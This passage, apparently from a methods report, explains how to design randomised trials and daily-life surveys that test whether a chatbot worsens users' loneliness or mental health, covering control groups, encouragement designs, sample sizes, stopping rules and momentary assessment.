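| Organisation | The public product with its usual support | Extra staff who read conversations and step in |
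| Flexibility of delivery | The chatbot discusses whatever users bring up | Set topics and scripted exercises |
| Flexibility of adherence | No minimum or maximum use | A daily quota with reminders |
| Follow-up | One questionnaire at six months, plus hospital records | Daily surveys and weekly calls |
| Primary outcome | Loneliness or suicide attempts | Ratings of transcripts |
| Primary analysis | Everyone, in the group they were assigned to | Only people who followed instructions |

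Trials usually score high in some domains and low in others. In a French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Pre-Analysis Plan*) let participants choose their own AI tool, never saw the conversations, and sent only two questionnaires, 28 days apart. This is close to ordinary use, but they also told participants to have at least one conversation a day about personal matters, which most people would not do unprompted. Eligibility rules can be just as restrictive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) screened 7,900 people to recruit ChatGPT users. Only 1,250 qualified, partly because participants had to use Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

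Two of the domains, delivery and follow-up, are particularly difficult for chatbot trials. Ordinary delivery includes updates, but a safety claim applies to one version. Researchers can freeze the version for their participants, which gives a clear result about a product that other users no longer have, or allow updates, which gives a result about a series of versions. Follow-up is difficult because questions can change behaviour. Zhao and colleagues sent 11 daily surveys that asked, among other things, how many people participants had interacted with. Both groups answered them, so the surveys alone don't explain the difference between the groups, but they may have encouraged everyone to be more sociable.

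Choosing a primary outcome also involves a compromise. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that the most clinically meaningful outcomes, such as deaths, are often the hardest to attribute to a language model. PRECIS-2 covers only how well a trial's results apply elsewhere, so even a trial that scores 5 in every domain could be untrustworthy, for example because it lost half its participants.

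### What researchers can randomise

The most direct design randomly assigns people to have access to the chatbot or not, and so tests the effect of having access. But if the product is free and public, people in the control group can sign up anyway, and adults who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find. Zhao and colleagues therefore took access away instead, assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations.

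Because the extension blocked every major assistant, the trial supports a claim about AI assistants in general rather than one version of ChatGPT. But people who depended heavily on a chatbot may have refused to give it up for $40 a week, so the sample may underrepresent them. Stopping also differs from never having started, just as a smoker's first two weeks without cigarettes differ from a non-smoker's ordinary life.

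If researchers cannot control access, they can randomise an encouragement to use the product. Green, Augustine and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a Digital Marketplace for Family Planning*, studied a text-message service in Kenya that anyone in the county could use. They enrolled 112 women and sent half an invitation to try it and about $2 of phone credit. The others got messages that did not mention the service. Four months later, 34% of the invited women had tried it, compared with 2% of the rest. Such a trial provides evidence about people who use a product because they were encouraged to, but little about those who would have used it anyway, who probably include the heaviest users. It also fails if hardly anyone responds to the encouragement.

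Researchers can also give everyone a chatbot and randomise one of its features. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They could test whether an engaging voice leaves people lonelier than text does, but not whether the chatbot itself does harm, because all nine groups had one.

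Randomising whole versions has the same limitation, because the better version may still be worse than no chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) used Google's health app to compare a minimally prompted chatbot with an AI agent designed to help patients prepare for a medical appointment. A developer who must release one of two versions anyway can run such a trial cheaply. Schwartz and Lellouch argued that when two treatments are equally good, choosing either does no harm, so the only error to guard against is choosing the worse one. A trial designed only to avoid that error needs fewer than half the usual number of participants.

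Sometimes researchers randomise whole schools or clinics, in what is called a cluster trial. This makes sense when one person's use affects other people. If half the pupils in a class start confiding in a chatbot, the other half may lose some of their friends' company, and a comparison between the two halves would miss that harm. Comparing schools that have the chatbot with schools that don't would capture it. The drawback is that pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an unrelated person would. The number of participants needed rises by a factor of

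1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of people per cluster and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between clusters. With 200 pupils per school and a *ρ* of only 0.02, a trial needs about five times as many people.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every school starts without the chatbot and then gets it in random order until all of them have it. This design suits an education authority that has already decided to introduce the chatbot everywhere, and it can be used to estimate the effect of doing so. Its weakness is that more schools have the chatbot in the later months, so analysts have to separate the chatbot's effect from other changes over time, such as pupils getting lonelier as exams approach or the developer updating the model halfway through. They usually do this by assuming that these changes affect all schools equally, which is wrong for an update that reaches only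 the schools already using the chatbot.

### Choosing the control group

The control group should get the comparator named in the safety claim. In a pragmatic trial this is normally usual care, which for a chatbot means whatever people would do anyway. Fréget and colleagues told their control group to carry on as usual. That instruction is the closest match to the running example, but people's usual behaviour varies and keeps changing, so researchers have to record it.

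A waiting list is a common alternative. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) used one in a six-week trial of an AI well-being app with 486 students. Waiting lists help with recruitment because everyone eventually gets the product. But people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere, and some may feel worse because they have to wait. Both effects would make the control group lonelier and so hide harm caused by the chatbot. Advisers to the FDA have also questioned waiting lists.

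A sham control resembles the real product but lacks its active ingredient. *Bloom* (2025) came close to this, giving 54 people a coaching app for four weeks, either with or without its language model. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) instead compared three weeks of using the companion chatbot Replika with three weeks of playing word games. Such controls help separate the effect of conversation from the effect of having an app or spending time on a phone, and makers of some approved medical software have used sham apps for the same reason. But these controls are better suited to explaining what causes an effect than to measuring the effect of ordinary use. Few people would replace a chatbot with word games, and if the games also made people lonelier, the comparison would understate the chatbot's harm.

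For medical advice, the natural comparator is a search engine, which most of the control group in the Oxford study used. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of laboratory skills, also used an internet-only control group. This comparison is getting harder because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. If researchers block those answers, the control group no longer has an ordinary search engine.

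Human contact is a more demanding comparator. In a trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), students texted a chatbot, texted another student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student were less lonely two weeks later. Because the journal group did not become less lonely either, the more likely explanation is that the chatbot did not help, rather than that it caused harm. Without that group, the gap between the two texting groups could have looked like harm from the chatbot.

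### Blinding and the use of other chatbots

Chatbot trials can't use the equivalent of a dummy pill to blind participants, because people know whether they have been talking to a chatbot. Loneliness scores come from participants' own answers, so someone who has read that chatbots make people lonely may report more loneliness after using one. Zhao and colleagues had their control group give up AI for one day partly to reduce the influence of such expectations.

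Schwartz and Lellouch's pragmatic approach treats the effects of belief as part of the treatment. That is reasonable if ordinary users hold the same beliefs, but joining a study of chatbots and loneliness can change what people expect. Researchers can limit the problem by adding outcomes that are less open to suggestion, such as hospital records or the number of dinners eaten alone, which Fréget and colleagues counted. They can also hide from the data analysts which group is which. Blinding participants is much easier when the trial compares two versions of a chatbot, because they need not know which one they have.

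People in the control group may also use other chatbots, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Suppose a chatbot and its rivals all worsen their users' loneliness by 0.15 standard deviations. If 90% of the treatment group uses the chatbot and 40% of the control group uses a rival, the trial will measure a difference of only 0.075, which is inside the 0.1 margin. That would be fair evidence that people are no worse off with this chatbot than with access only to its rivals, but badly misleading as evidence about how they would fare without chatbots. Researchers should therefore measure chatbot use in both groups, and developers should state in the claim whether the comparison includes rival products.

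### Intention to treat and the effect of actual use

Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did afterwards. A participant who was assigned the chatbot and never opened it still counts in the chatbot group, because leaving such people out would undo the randomisation. If some participants stop using the chatbot because it makes them feel worse, a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who followed their assignment, would exclude the people who were harmed. An as-treated analysis, which regroups people by what they actually used, would bring back confounding. *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* describes both analyses as subject to selection bias.

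Such exclusions changed the result of a trial of the drug Anturane in heart attack survivors. The researchers left some patients out of the results they submitted to the FDA. When a reanalysis included those patients, the drug's apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant.

Intention-to-treat analysis suits pragmatic trials because people also ignore or abandon what they are offered in ordinary life, as Armitage (1998) observed in *Attitudes in clinical trials*. But it works properly only if researchers learn what happened to every participant. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, their absence could account for some of the measured effect. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for unequal dropout and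 got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

Intention to treat also has a serious weakness in non-inferiority trials, since low use shrinks any harm towards zero. Researchers can deal with this by estimating the effect on the people whose use changed:

*effect of use* = (*Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub>) / (*U*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>0</sub>)

*Y* is average loneliness and *U* is the share of people who use the chatbot, with 1 for the encouraged group and 0 for the other. Suppose 50% of the encouraged group and 20% of the other group use the chatbot, and the encouraged group is lonelier by 0.03 standard deviations. The encouragement led an extra 30% of people to use the chatbot. If those people account for the whole difference in loneliness, the average effect on them is 0.03 / 0.30, or 0.1 standard deviations.

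*Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) sets out when this division is valid. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* (Seuc, Peregoudov and colleagues, 2013) explains the reasoning by sorting people into four types. Compliers use the chatbot only if encouraged, always-takers use it either way, never-takers never use it, and defiers use it only if not encouraged. If there are no defiers, the 20% who use the chatbot without encouragement are always-takers. The 50% who use it in the encouraged group are always-takers and compliers together, so compliers make up the remaining 30%.

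The calculation depends on five assumptions. Researchers must assign the encouragement at random, and it must lead some people to use the product. Both are easy to check, but the other three are not:

- One participant's assignment must not affect another's loneliness. This fails if a user's friends are also in the trial and see less of that person. In a cluster trial, the assumption has to hold only between clusters.
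- There must be no defiers, such as people so annoyed by the invitation that they stop using the chatbot.
- The encouragement must affect loneliness only by changing whether people use the chatbot.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for chatbots. An instruction to discuss personal matters every day might make people brood over their problems even if they never open the app. The encouragement might also lead always-takers to chat daily instead of weekly. The formula would attribute any resulting loneliness to the compliers and exaggerate the effect on them.

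Even when all five assumptions hold, the result applies only to compliers, and researchers can't tell exactly who they are. The running example is about people who already use the chatbot, but an invitation to start using it would mostly provide evidence about newcomers. Encouraging a random group of current users to take a break would fit the claim better, though the result still wouldn't apply to anyone who refused to stop.

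### How many people the loneliness claim needs

The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² / (*δ* − *d*)²

Here *δ* is the margin and *d* is the true difference in loneliness, both in standard deviations. The value of *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96 if researchers accept a 2.5% chance of passing a chatbot whose true effect is exactly at the margin, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 1.28 for 90% power. With a margin of 0.1 and a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness (*d* = 0), the formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.1², or about 2,100 people per group. Allowing for 20% dropout raises this to about 2,600. If the chatbot actually worsens loneliness by 0.05, the trial needs about 8,400 people per group, before dropout, to show that the effect is below 0.1.

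An encouragement design needs far more people. If the encouragement changes use for 30% of participants, an effect of 0.1 on those people produces a difference of only 0.03 between the groups. Excluding a difference that small requires about 11 times as many people (1/0.3²).

| Difference in use between groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 2,100 |
| 80 | 3,300 |
| 50 | 8,400 |
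| 30 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 210,000 |

Green and colleagues used the same rule when they planned their trial in Kenya. They expected a 60-point difference in use, which raised the required sample from 50 to 139. The actual difference was 32 points, which would have required a sample of about 485. They also reached only 45% of the women at follow-up. They estimated that the service increased contraceptive use among compliers by 41 percentage points, but the interval ran from a decrease of 3 to an increase of 85.

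Researchers can reduce the number of participants needed by also measuring loneliness at the start. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves that number. Fréget and colleagues planned for 4,000 people per group after dropout and did not assume this reduction. Without the adjustment, a trial of that size could test the 0.1 margin among compliers only if the proportion of users differed between the groups by more than 70 percentage points.

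### Consent, people at high risk and stopping rules

People who join a trial have to know roughly what they are agreeing to, but a full explanation can spoil an encouragement design because the control group then learns about the product. Green and colleagues told all the women that they might later hear from a partner organisation about family planning, and then invited only half of them. Partial disclosure is defensible for a service that anyone could already use, but it would be harder to justify if the encouragement exposed people to a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

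Trials often exclude people who are suicidal or seriously ill. Loudon and colleagues lower a trial's eligibility score for excluding people because ethical approval would be difficult or because they have mental health problems. They make an exception for known safety risks, since those patients would not get the treatment in usual care either. That exception does not apply to public chatbots, because people in crisis can use them. Suppose a chatbot worsens loneliness by 0.6 standard deviations in the most vulnerable fifth of its users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.12, so a claim that the chatbot does not worsen loneliness on average would be false, but a trial that excluded the vulnerable fifth would find no effect.

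Trials can include vulnerable people. For *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) enrolled 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress in a trial of an AI mental health app. With a general-purpose chatbot, asking vulnerable users to cut back is easier to justify than asking vulnerable non-users to start, although losing the chatbot could hurt someone who relies on it for support. Armitage discusses the conflict between individual ethics, which puts the participant first, and collective ethics, which gives weight to everyone who will benefit from the results. If researchers exclude high-risk people, the developer should not extend its safety claim to them.

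Researchers also need stopping rules, which set out in advance how much evidence of harm would end the trial early. An independent board usually applies them by checking the results at planned intervals. The rules have to allow for these repeated checks, because a board that tests a harmless chatbot's data five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

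Statistical rules are of little use for the most serious events in a trial of this size. If 3 in every 1,000 people attempt suicide within six months, there would be about six attempts in each group of 2,100. A split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The board therefore has to examine each case, ideally with the participant's permission to read the conversations. Fréget and colleagues never saw the conversations, which protected participants' privacy but meant that nobody could notice from the chats that someone was in danger. Researchers who do notice such danger have to offer help, even though ordinary users would not get it and the trial may then understate the harm.

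### Are trials too slow for chatbots?

The French trial shows that trials can be fairly quick, though many developers would object that they take too long, cost too much and are out of date by the time they finish. The trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), scheduled the conversations for 26 January to 28 February. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the final number of participants at 12,365, and the results were public by August. But the participants used AI for only four weeks, and a six-month claim would still take at least six months to test.

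Paying 2,100 people $40 a week to give up a chatbot for six months would cost about $2.2 million, or 22 cents for each of the chatbot's 10 million users. That is substantial but manageable for a large company. A cheaper option is to imitate a trial with existing data. Researchers write down the trial they would have liked to run, then use the data to compare people who would have been in its two groups, adjusting for the differences they can measure. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) did this with three waves of a US survey. This method is much faster than recruiting participants, but it cannot remove confounding by factors the survey did not measure.

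Frequent updates are a more serious problem. Medical researchers faced a similar one during the Covid-19 pandemic, when new candidate treatments kept appearing. One answer was the platform trial, which has a single set of rules and a shared control group, and lets researchers add or drop treatments while it is running. RECOVERY, a British platform trial, enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and by June had shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths.

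A platform trial of chatbots could add each major version as it came out. It could also be adaptive, meaning that researchers change it in response to early results, under rules fixed in advance. For example, they could stop assigning people to a version that was clearly making them lonelier. Testing six versions in separate trials would take about 25,200 people, but testing them at the same time against one shared control group would take 14,700. The difference is smaller when versions arrive one after another, because researchers should compare each version only with control participants from the same months. Otherwise, a version released in winter could look worse than one released in summer for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

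Even a platform trial could not produce six-month results for a new version by the day of its release, so developers would still have to argue that the version is similar enough to one already tested in the trial. A shorter randomised comparison of the two versions could support that argument, but it would miss any harm that takes months to appear.

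## Measuring effects on users in daily life

A randomised trial can detect harm only in the outcomes it measures, so the choice of outcomes can decide the result. The UBC trial had 296 participants, according to *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot than after writing in a journal, but two weeks later they were no less lonely. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI made people less lonely but had no significant effect on their mood or general well-being. If both studies had measured only mood, the chatbot would have appeared helpful and the second study would have found no sign of harm from AI assistants.

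### Choosing scales

Researchers usually start with a validated scale, a questionnaire that others have checked against independent evidence such as a clinician's diagnosis. The PHQ-8, a common scale for depression, has eight questions about the past two weeks. Each is worth 0 to 3 points, and a total of 10 is the usual cutoff for moderate depression. The longer PHQ-9 adds a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Researchers often omit that question because they can't respond quickly to someone who reports such thoughts, but a study that uses only the PHQ-8 has no evidence about suicidal thinking.

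The 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale also has eight-item and three-item versions. Scales for dependence on chatbots are much newer. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, measured problematic use with a scale published only the year before. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, found no established Chinese measures of companion chatbot use or its effect on offline social life, and wrote new questions for a survey of 843 people.

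Two reasonable measures of loneliness can also give different results. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later when they used a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. A developer could report whichever result looked better, so developers making a safety claim should name the scale in advance.

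### How much change matters to a person

Researchers can estimate the smallest change that matters by asking participants how much better or worse they feel than before, then averaging the change in score among those who say "a little worse". For the PHQ-9, five points is a common rule of thumb. Loneliness scales don't seem to have an equally accepted figure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set 0.10 as their smallest effect of interest in *The Rise of AI Companions*, but that threshold is for group averages and isn't evidence of what one person would notice.

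To count the users who get much worse, a developer has to know the smallest change that matters. In the running example, suppose that change is one standard deviation, and that scores six months apart have a correlation of 0.7. If scores follow a bell curve, about 10% of people would get at least that much lonelier even without the chatbot. If the chatbot made everyone lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 12%. Among 10 million users, that is roughly 240,000 more people.

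### Behaviour and harms that no scale covers

Behaviour can reveal harm that mood scores miss. In the daily surveys by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks reported interacting with more people than the control group did, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the gap widened during the break. Phones can record some behaviour without users having to report it. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Outcomes of a Mobile Adaptation*, a pilot study of a loneliness programme for students, an app logged time spent with other people, outings, texts and calls. Watches and phones can also estimate sleep, but they cannot show whether a chatbot or something else kept someone awake.

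Some possible harms have no established scale, such as a growing conviction that the chatbot has chosen the user for a mission. Researchers can instead ask users how the chatbot has affected them. Xiao's survey, for example, measured "self-attributed offline social displacement", meaning users' own judgement that the chatbot had replaced time with people. But users cannot observe how they would have lived without the chatbot, so it is better to ask everyone in a randomised trial how much time they spent with friends and compare the groups.

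Open-ended questions can reveal effects that researchers did not anticipate. When Zhao and colleagues asked people who had given up AI how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 8.8% described worse or mixed results. In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

### The case for measuring people as well as transcripts

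Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that even a careful reading of transcripts is not enough to judge safety. Two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind. In psychiatry, some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose speech is disorganised may be no danger to anyone. A user can also lose sleep, chat compulsively or withdraw from friends without the chatbot writing anything unsafe.

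One proposal is to ask people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how agitated or energised they are (arousal), and how strongly they want to keep chatting. Researchers would then look at how they slept that night and what they did afterwards. If the chatbot suggested getting help, researchers should find out whether they did.

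These measures could give early warning of harm that would take months to show up in hospital records. But Morrin and colleagues propose a research agenda and present no data, and for now their measures are surrogate outcomes too. Greater certainty, for example, is a good result if a user has become convinced that chest pain needs an ambulance. To show that the measures work, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whether those who became more certain or agitated later came to harm. The questions may also work less well for adolescents and people with severe mental illness.

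### How ecological momentary assessment works

Questionnaires about the past two weeks depend on memory, and people tend to remember intense and recent moments best. Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) avoids much of this problem by sending people short questions during their daily lives, usually by phone.

Survey prompts sent at random times give the fairest picture of a whole day. In *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, researchers divided the time from 8 am to 10 pm into eight equal blocks and sent a prompt at a random moment in each, for seven days. In a study of chatbot users, some prompts will arrive during a conversation with the chatbot and many will not, so researchers can compare users' answers in the two situations.

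Asking questions at fixed times suits outcomes that cover a whole day or night, such as sleep. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, used a morning check-in and an evening reflection. But people know when the questions are coming and may plan around them.

Survey prompts tied to a conversation capture its immediate effect. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), users of a stress-management chatbot rated their mood before and after each session. This schedule collects no data on days without a conversation and collects the most from the heaviest users. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked users of role-play companions about their mood at login and after five and ten minutes of chatting. Those answers cannot show how users felt after they closed the app. A study of a general-purpose chatbot should probably combine randomly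 timed prompts with a question after some conversations and another an hour or two later.

Each survey prompt has to be short. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* tested a set of 11 statements, including "I feel lonely" and "I cannot stop overthinking things". The time period a question covers also matters. Asking about loneliness "right now" misses episodes between prompts. Asking about the last hour captures more of them, but if the question follows a ten-minute chat, the answer mostly reflects how the person felt before the chat.

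Asking each person the same question repeatedly makes their average answer more precise. Suppose half the variation in single answers comes from lasting differences between people and half from passing moods. Averaging 50 answers per person removes nearly all the variation from moods, so a trial needs only about half as many participants to detect the same difference in points. Averaging also shrinks the standard deviation, so a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in single answers becomes about 0.14 in personal averages. Whoever makes the claim therefore has to state which standard deviation the margin uses.

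### Missed prompts and the effect of being asked

People answer about four in five survey prompts in a typical study. *Understanding health behaviours in context* pooled 348 studies and found a response rate of 81.4%. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* found a rate of 78.55%, but estimated that the rate in a new study could be anywhere from 49% to 93%. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 Europeans received more than 11 prompts a day and answered 63.4% of them. They responded less at weekends, and less to random prompts than to ones triggered by their activity. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021), a review of 488 studies, found that response rates fall as the number of prompts and the number of days increase.

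Results can be biased even when the response rate is good, if people skip prompts when they feel low. Suppose people in one group are lonely 30% of the time, and answer 60% of prompts when lonely and 90% otherwise. Their overall response rate is 81%, about the usual figure, but only 22% of their answers will report loneliness. In a second group that is lonely 40% of the time and responds in the same way, 31% will. The true difference of 10 percentage points between the groups therefore shrinks to less than 9, which favours the product in a non-inferiority trial.

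A missed survey prompt leaves no record of the participant's mood, but researchers can check whether people who report feeling low are more likely to miss the next prompt. If participants share their chatbot usage records, researchers can also check whether they were chatting when they missed a prompt. Published chatbot studies do not appear to have tested whether missed prompts depend on mood.

Asking people how they feel may also change how they feel. Someone who is asked "How lonely are you?" eight times a day might brood on it or phone a friend. Asking both groups in a trial the same questions protects the comparison only if the questions affect both groups equally. They may not if people in the chatbot group open the chatbot after reporting that they feel lonely. Researchers could measure this by adding participants who answer questions only at the beginning and end of the trial. This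 does not seem to have been tried with chatbots either.

### Separating usual use from day-to-day changes

EMA provides many answers from each person, so researchers can ask whether people who chat more are lonelier than people who chat less, and also whether a given person is lonelier on days with more chatting. The first is a between-person effect and the second a within-person effect. A standard model estimates both:

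*L*<sub>it</sub> = *a* + *B* × *M*<sub>i</sub> + *W* × (*C*<sub>it</sub> − *M*<sub>i</sub>) + *u*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>it</sub>

*L*<sub>it</sub> is the loneliness of person *i* on the evening of day *t*, and *C*<sub>it</sub> is how many minutes that person chatted during the day. *M*<sub>i</sub> is the person's usual daily minutes, so the term in brackets is how far that day was above or below the usual. *B* is the between-person effect and *W* is the within-person effect. The constant *a* sets the overall level, *u*<sub>i</sub> accounts for people who are more or less lonely for other reasons, and *e*<sub>it</sub> covers everything else about that day.

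The two effects can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with loneliness scored from 0 to 100.

| User | Usual chatting per day | Loneliness after 10 minutes less than usual | Loneliness after a usual day | Loneliness after 10 minutes more than usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| B | 60 minutes | 42 | 40 | 38 |
| C | 100 minutes | 52 | 50 | 48 |

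User C chats 80 minutes a day more than user A and is 20 points lonelier, so *B* is 0.25 points per minute. But all three users are less lonely after chatting more than usual, and *W* is −0.2. Pooling the nine days without separating the two effects would give 0.22 more points of loneliness for each extra minute. A newspaper could then report that chatting makes people lonelier, even though every user in the table was less lonely after chatting more.

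Concluding from *W* that the chatbot is safe would be the opposite mistake. A drink can ease someone's anxiety tonight while months of drinking make it worse, and a chatbot might relieve loneliness each evening while its user slowly loses touch with friends. When Zhao and colleagues removed AI, the fall in loneliness did not depend on people's previous daily minutes of use, but it was larger for people with older accounts. Harm may build up slowly, or early adopters may differ from later ones, since account age was not randomly assigned.

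*W* is also an average, and some users may get lonelier after chatting more even if most do not. Researchers can let *W* vary between people in the model, but they need many days of data from each person to estimate it well.

### Why the order of events does not prove cause

Within-person comparisons remove the influence of anything that stays the same, such as personality or childhood, but not of things that change from day to day. If someone quarrels with their partner on Monday, they may chat for two hours that night and feel lonely on Tuesday. In a lagged analysis, which uses one day's chatting to predict the next day's loneliness, Monday's chatting would seem to have caused Tuesday's loneliness, even if the quarrel caused both. A chatbot can also seem more helpful than it is, because people may open it when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a few hours later anyway.

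Surveys months apart can also miss effects that last only an evening. Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety later, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a model that separates each student's usual levels from departures from those levels, but it failed to produce a solution, so their results mix the two. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice, a year apart, and kept only 37.1% of them. It also changed its question about why people used chatbots between the surveys.

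### Micro-randomised trials

A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises a product feature for each person. In the running example, whenever a conversation passed 30 minutes, software could decide at random whether the chatbot suggests contacting a friend. An hour later, the user would report how lonely they felt. If 500 users each had 20 long conversations, the trial would have 10,000 randomised moments. Because the suggestions are random, users are no more likely to be having a bad day when they get one than when they don't.

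The result is a "causal excursion effect", the average short-term difference in outcome between delivering the feature at one of those moments and not delivering it. The average covers all users and whatever happened to them earlier in the trial.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied teaching rather than safety. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised on simulated patients, and after each session the software randomly assigned one of four review exercises. Students received a median of seven assignments each. They rated one exercise, which combined AI feedback with reflection on particular replies, 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than the simplest exercise (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). But in the session after it, they used fewer strong questions, one of the skills they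 were learning. Students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, so the scores may come mostly from the more interested students.

This method suits decisions about features, such as how warm a chatbot should sound or when it should suggest a break. Like other trials that randomise only a feature, it cannot show whether the chatbot itself leaves people lonelier. Lasting effects can also make the measured difference too small. If a suggestion on Monday leads someone to join a choir, they may still feel better on Wednesday, when the software withholds the suggestion. Researchers should not randomly withhold protections known to matter, such as crisis numbers for suicidal users.

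### EMA and diary studies of chatbot users so far

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have repeatedly questioned chatbot users in daily life. One of those in the table, by Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), was qualitative and paired people's diary entries with their chats and interviews.

| Study | People | When they answered | Included a group without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 11 daily surveys | Yes, by removing AI for 14 days |
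| UBC | 296 | Daily for two weeks | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues | 102 | Three times a day for seven days, while chatting | No |
| *MEM-STRESS* | 60 | Before and after 772 sessions | No |
| *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* | 19 of 24 finished | Morning, evening and when users chose, for 14 days | No |
| Volpato and colleagues | 24 | Diary entries about conversations | No |

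None of these studies appears to have sent prompts at random times, so there is little evidence about how users feel during the rest of the day. One reason may be that researchers want results they can compare with older ones. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a November 2026 study of a mental-health chatbot, used standard questionnaires instead of ecological momentary assessment for that reason.

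The study by Deng and colleagues is the most detailed of the six, but its evidence is weaker than its conclusions suggest. Participants' mood generally rose during their ten minutes of chatting. Over the first week, depression scores fell in the two groups with the highest scores. After a week without the chatbot, scores rose again in one of them, and the researchers concluded that short-term relief can mask longer-term deterioration. That group had only ten people, and the reported *p*-value of 0.040 doesn't match the test statistic (*Z* = 1.05), which would normally give about 0.29. Even if the rise was real, it came after people stopped using the chatbot, so it could reflect the loss of something helpful. Without a control group, the researchers also couldn't tell whether scores would have risen anyway.

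The same study reports 2,142 mood surveys, exactly 21 for each of its 102 participants. That is a perfect response rate, and the usual rate is 80%, so the figures probably cover only people who finished. The study also excluded people with serious mental-health conditions, and the 19-person companion study excluded anyone in psychological or psychiatric treatment, so neither covers the users who may be most at risk.

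In *MEM-STRESS*, people felt calmer and more positive after sessions with either of two chatbots. The study had no comparison group that spent the same amount of time doing something else, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbots.

### Linking answers to conversations

Researchers can learn much more from these survey answers if they also know what the chatbot wrote just before. They could check whether conversations that a model judge rates as harmful leave people more agitated or make them sleep less. If the conversations have neither effect, the judge may be measuring the wrong thing. Deng and colleagues had the data for a small version of this test, because they stored 17,305 exchanges under the same user IDs as the mood surveys.

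Usage records can also correct what people report about their own use. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it substantially less than the control group did. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent.

People seem more willing to share usage counts than the text of their chats. About 74% of the people who answered that follow-up survey shared their usage records, but only 237 of the 1,131 Character.AI users surveyed by Zhang and colleagues (21%) donated their chats. The two groups differ in other ways, but asking for intimate conversations will probably lose many of the users researchers most need to understand. Zhang and colleagues corrected for measured differences between the users who donated chats and those who didn't.

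People who know from the start that researchers will read their chats may write differently. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* therefore waited until the end to ask for consent to read the chats, when participants also knew what they would be sharing. But researchers who wait cannot see from the chats during the study that a participant is in danger.

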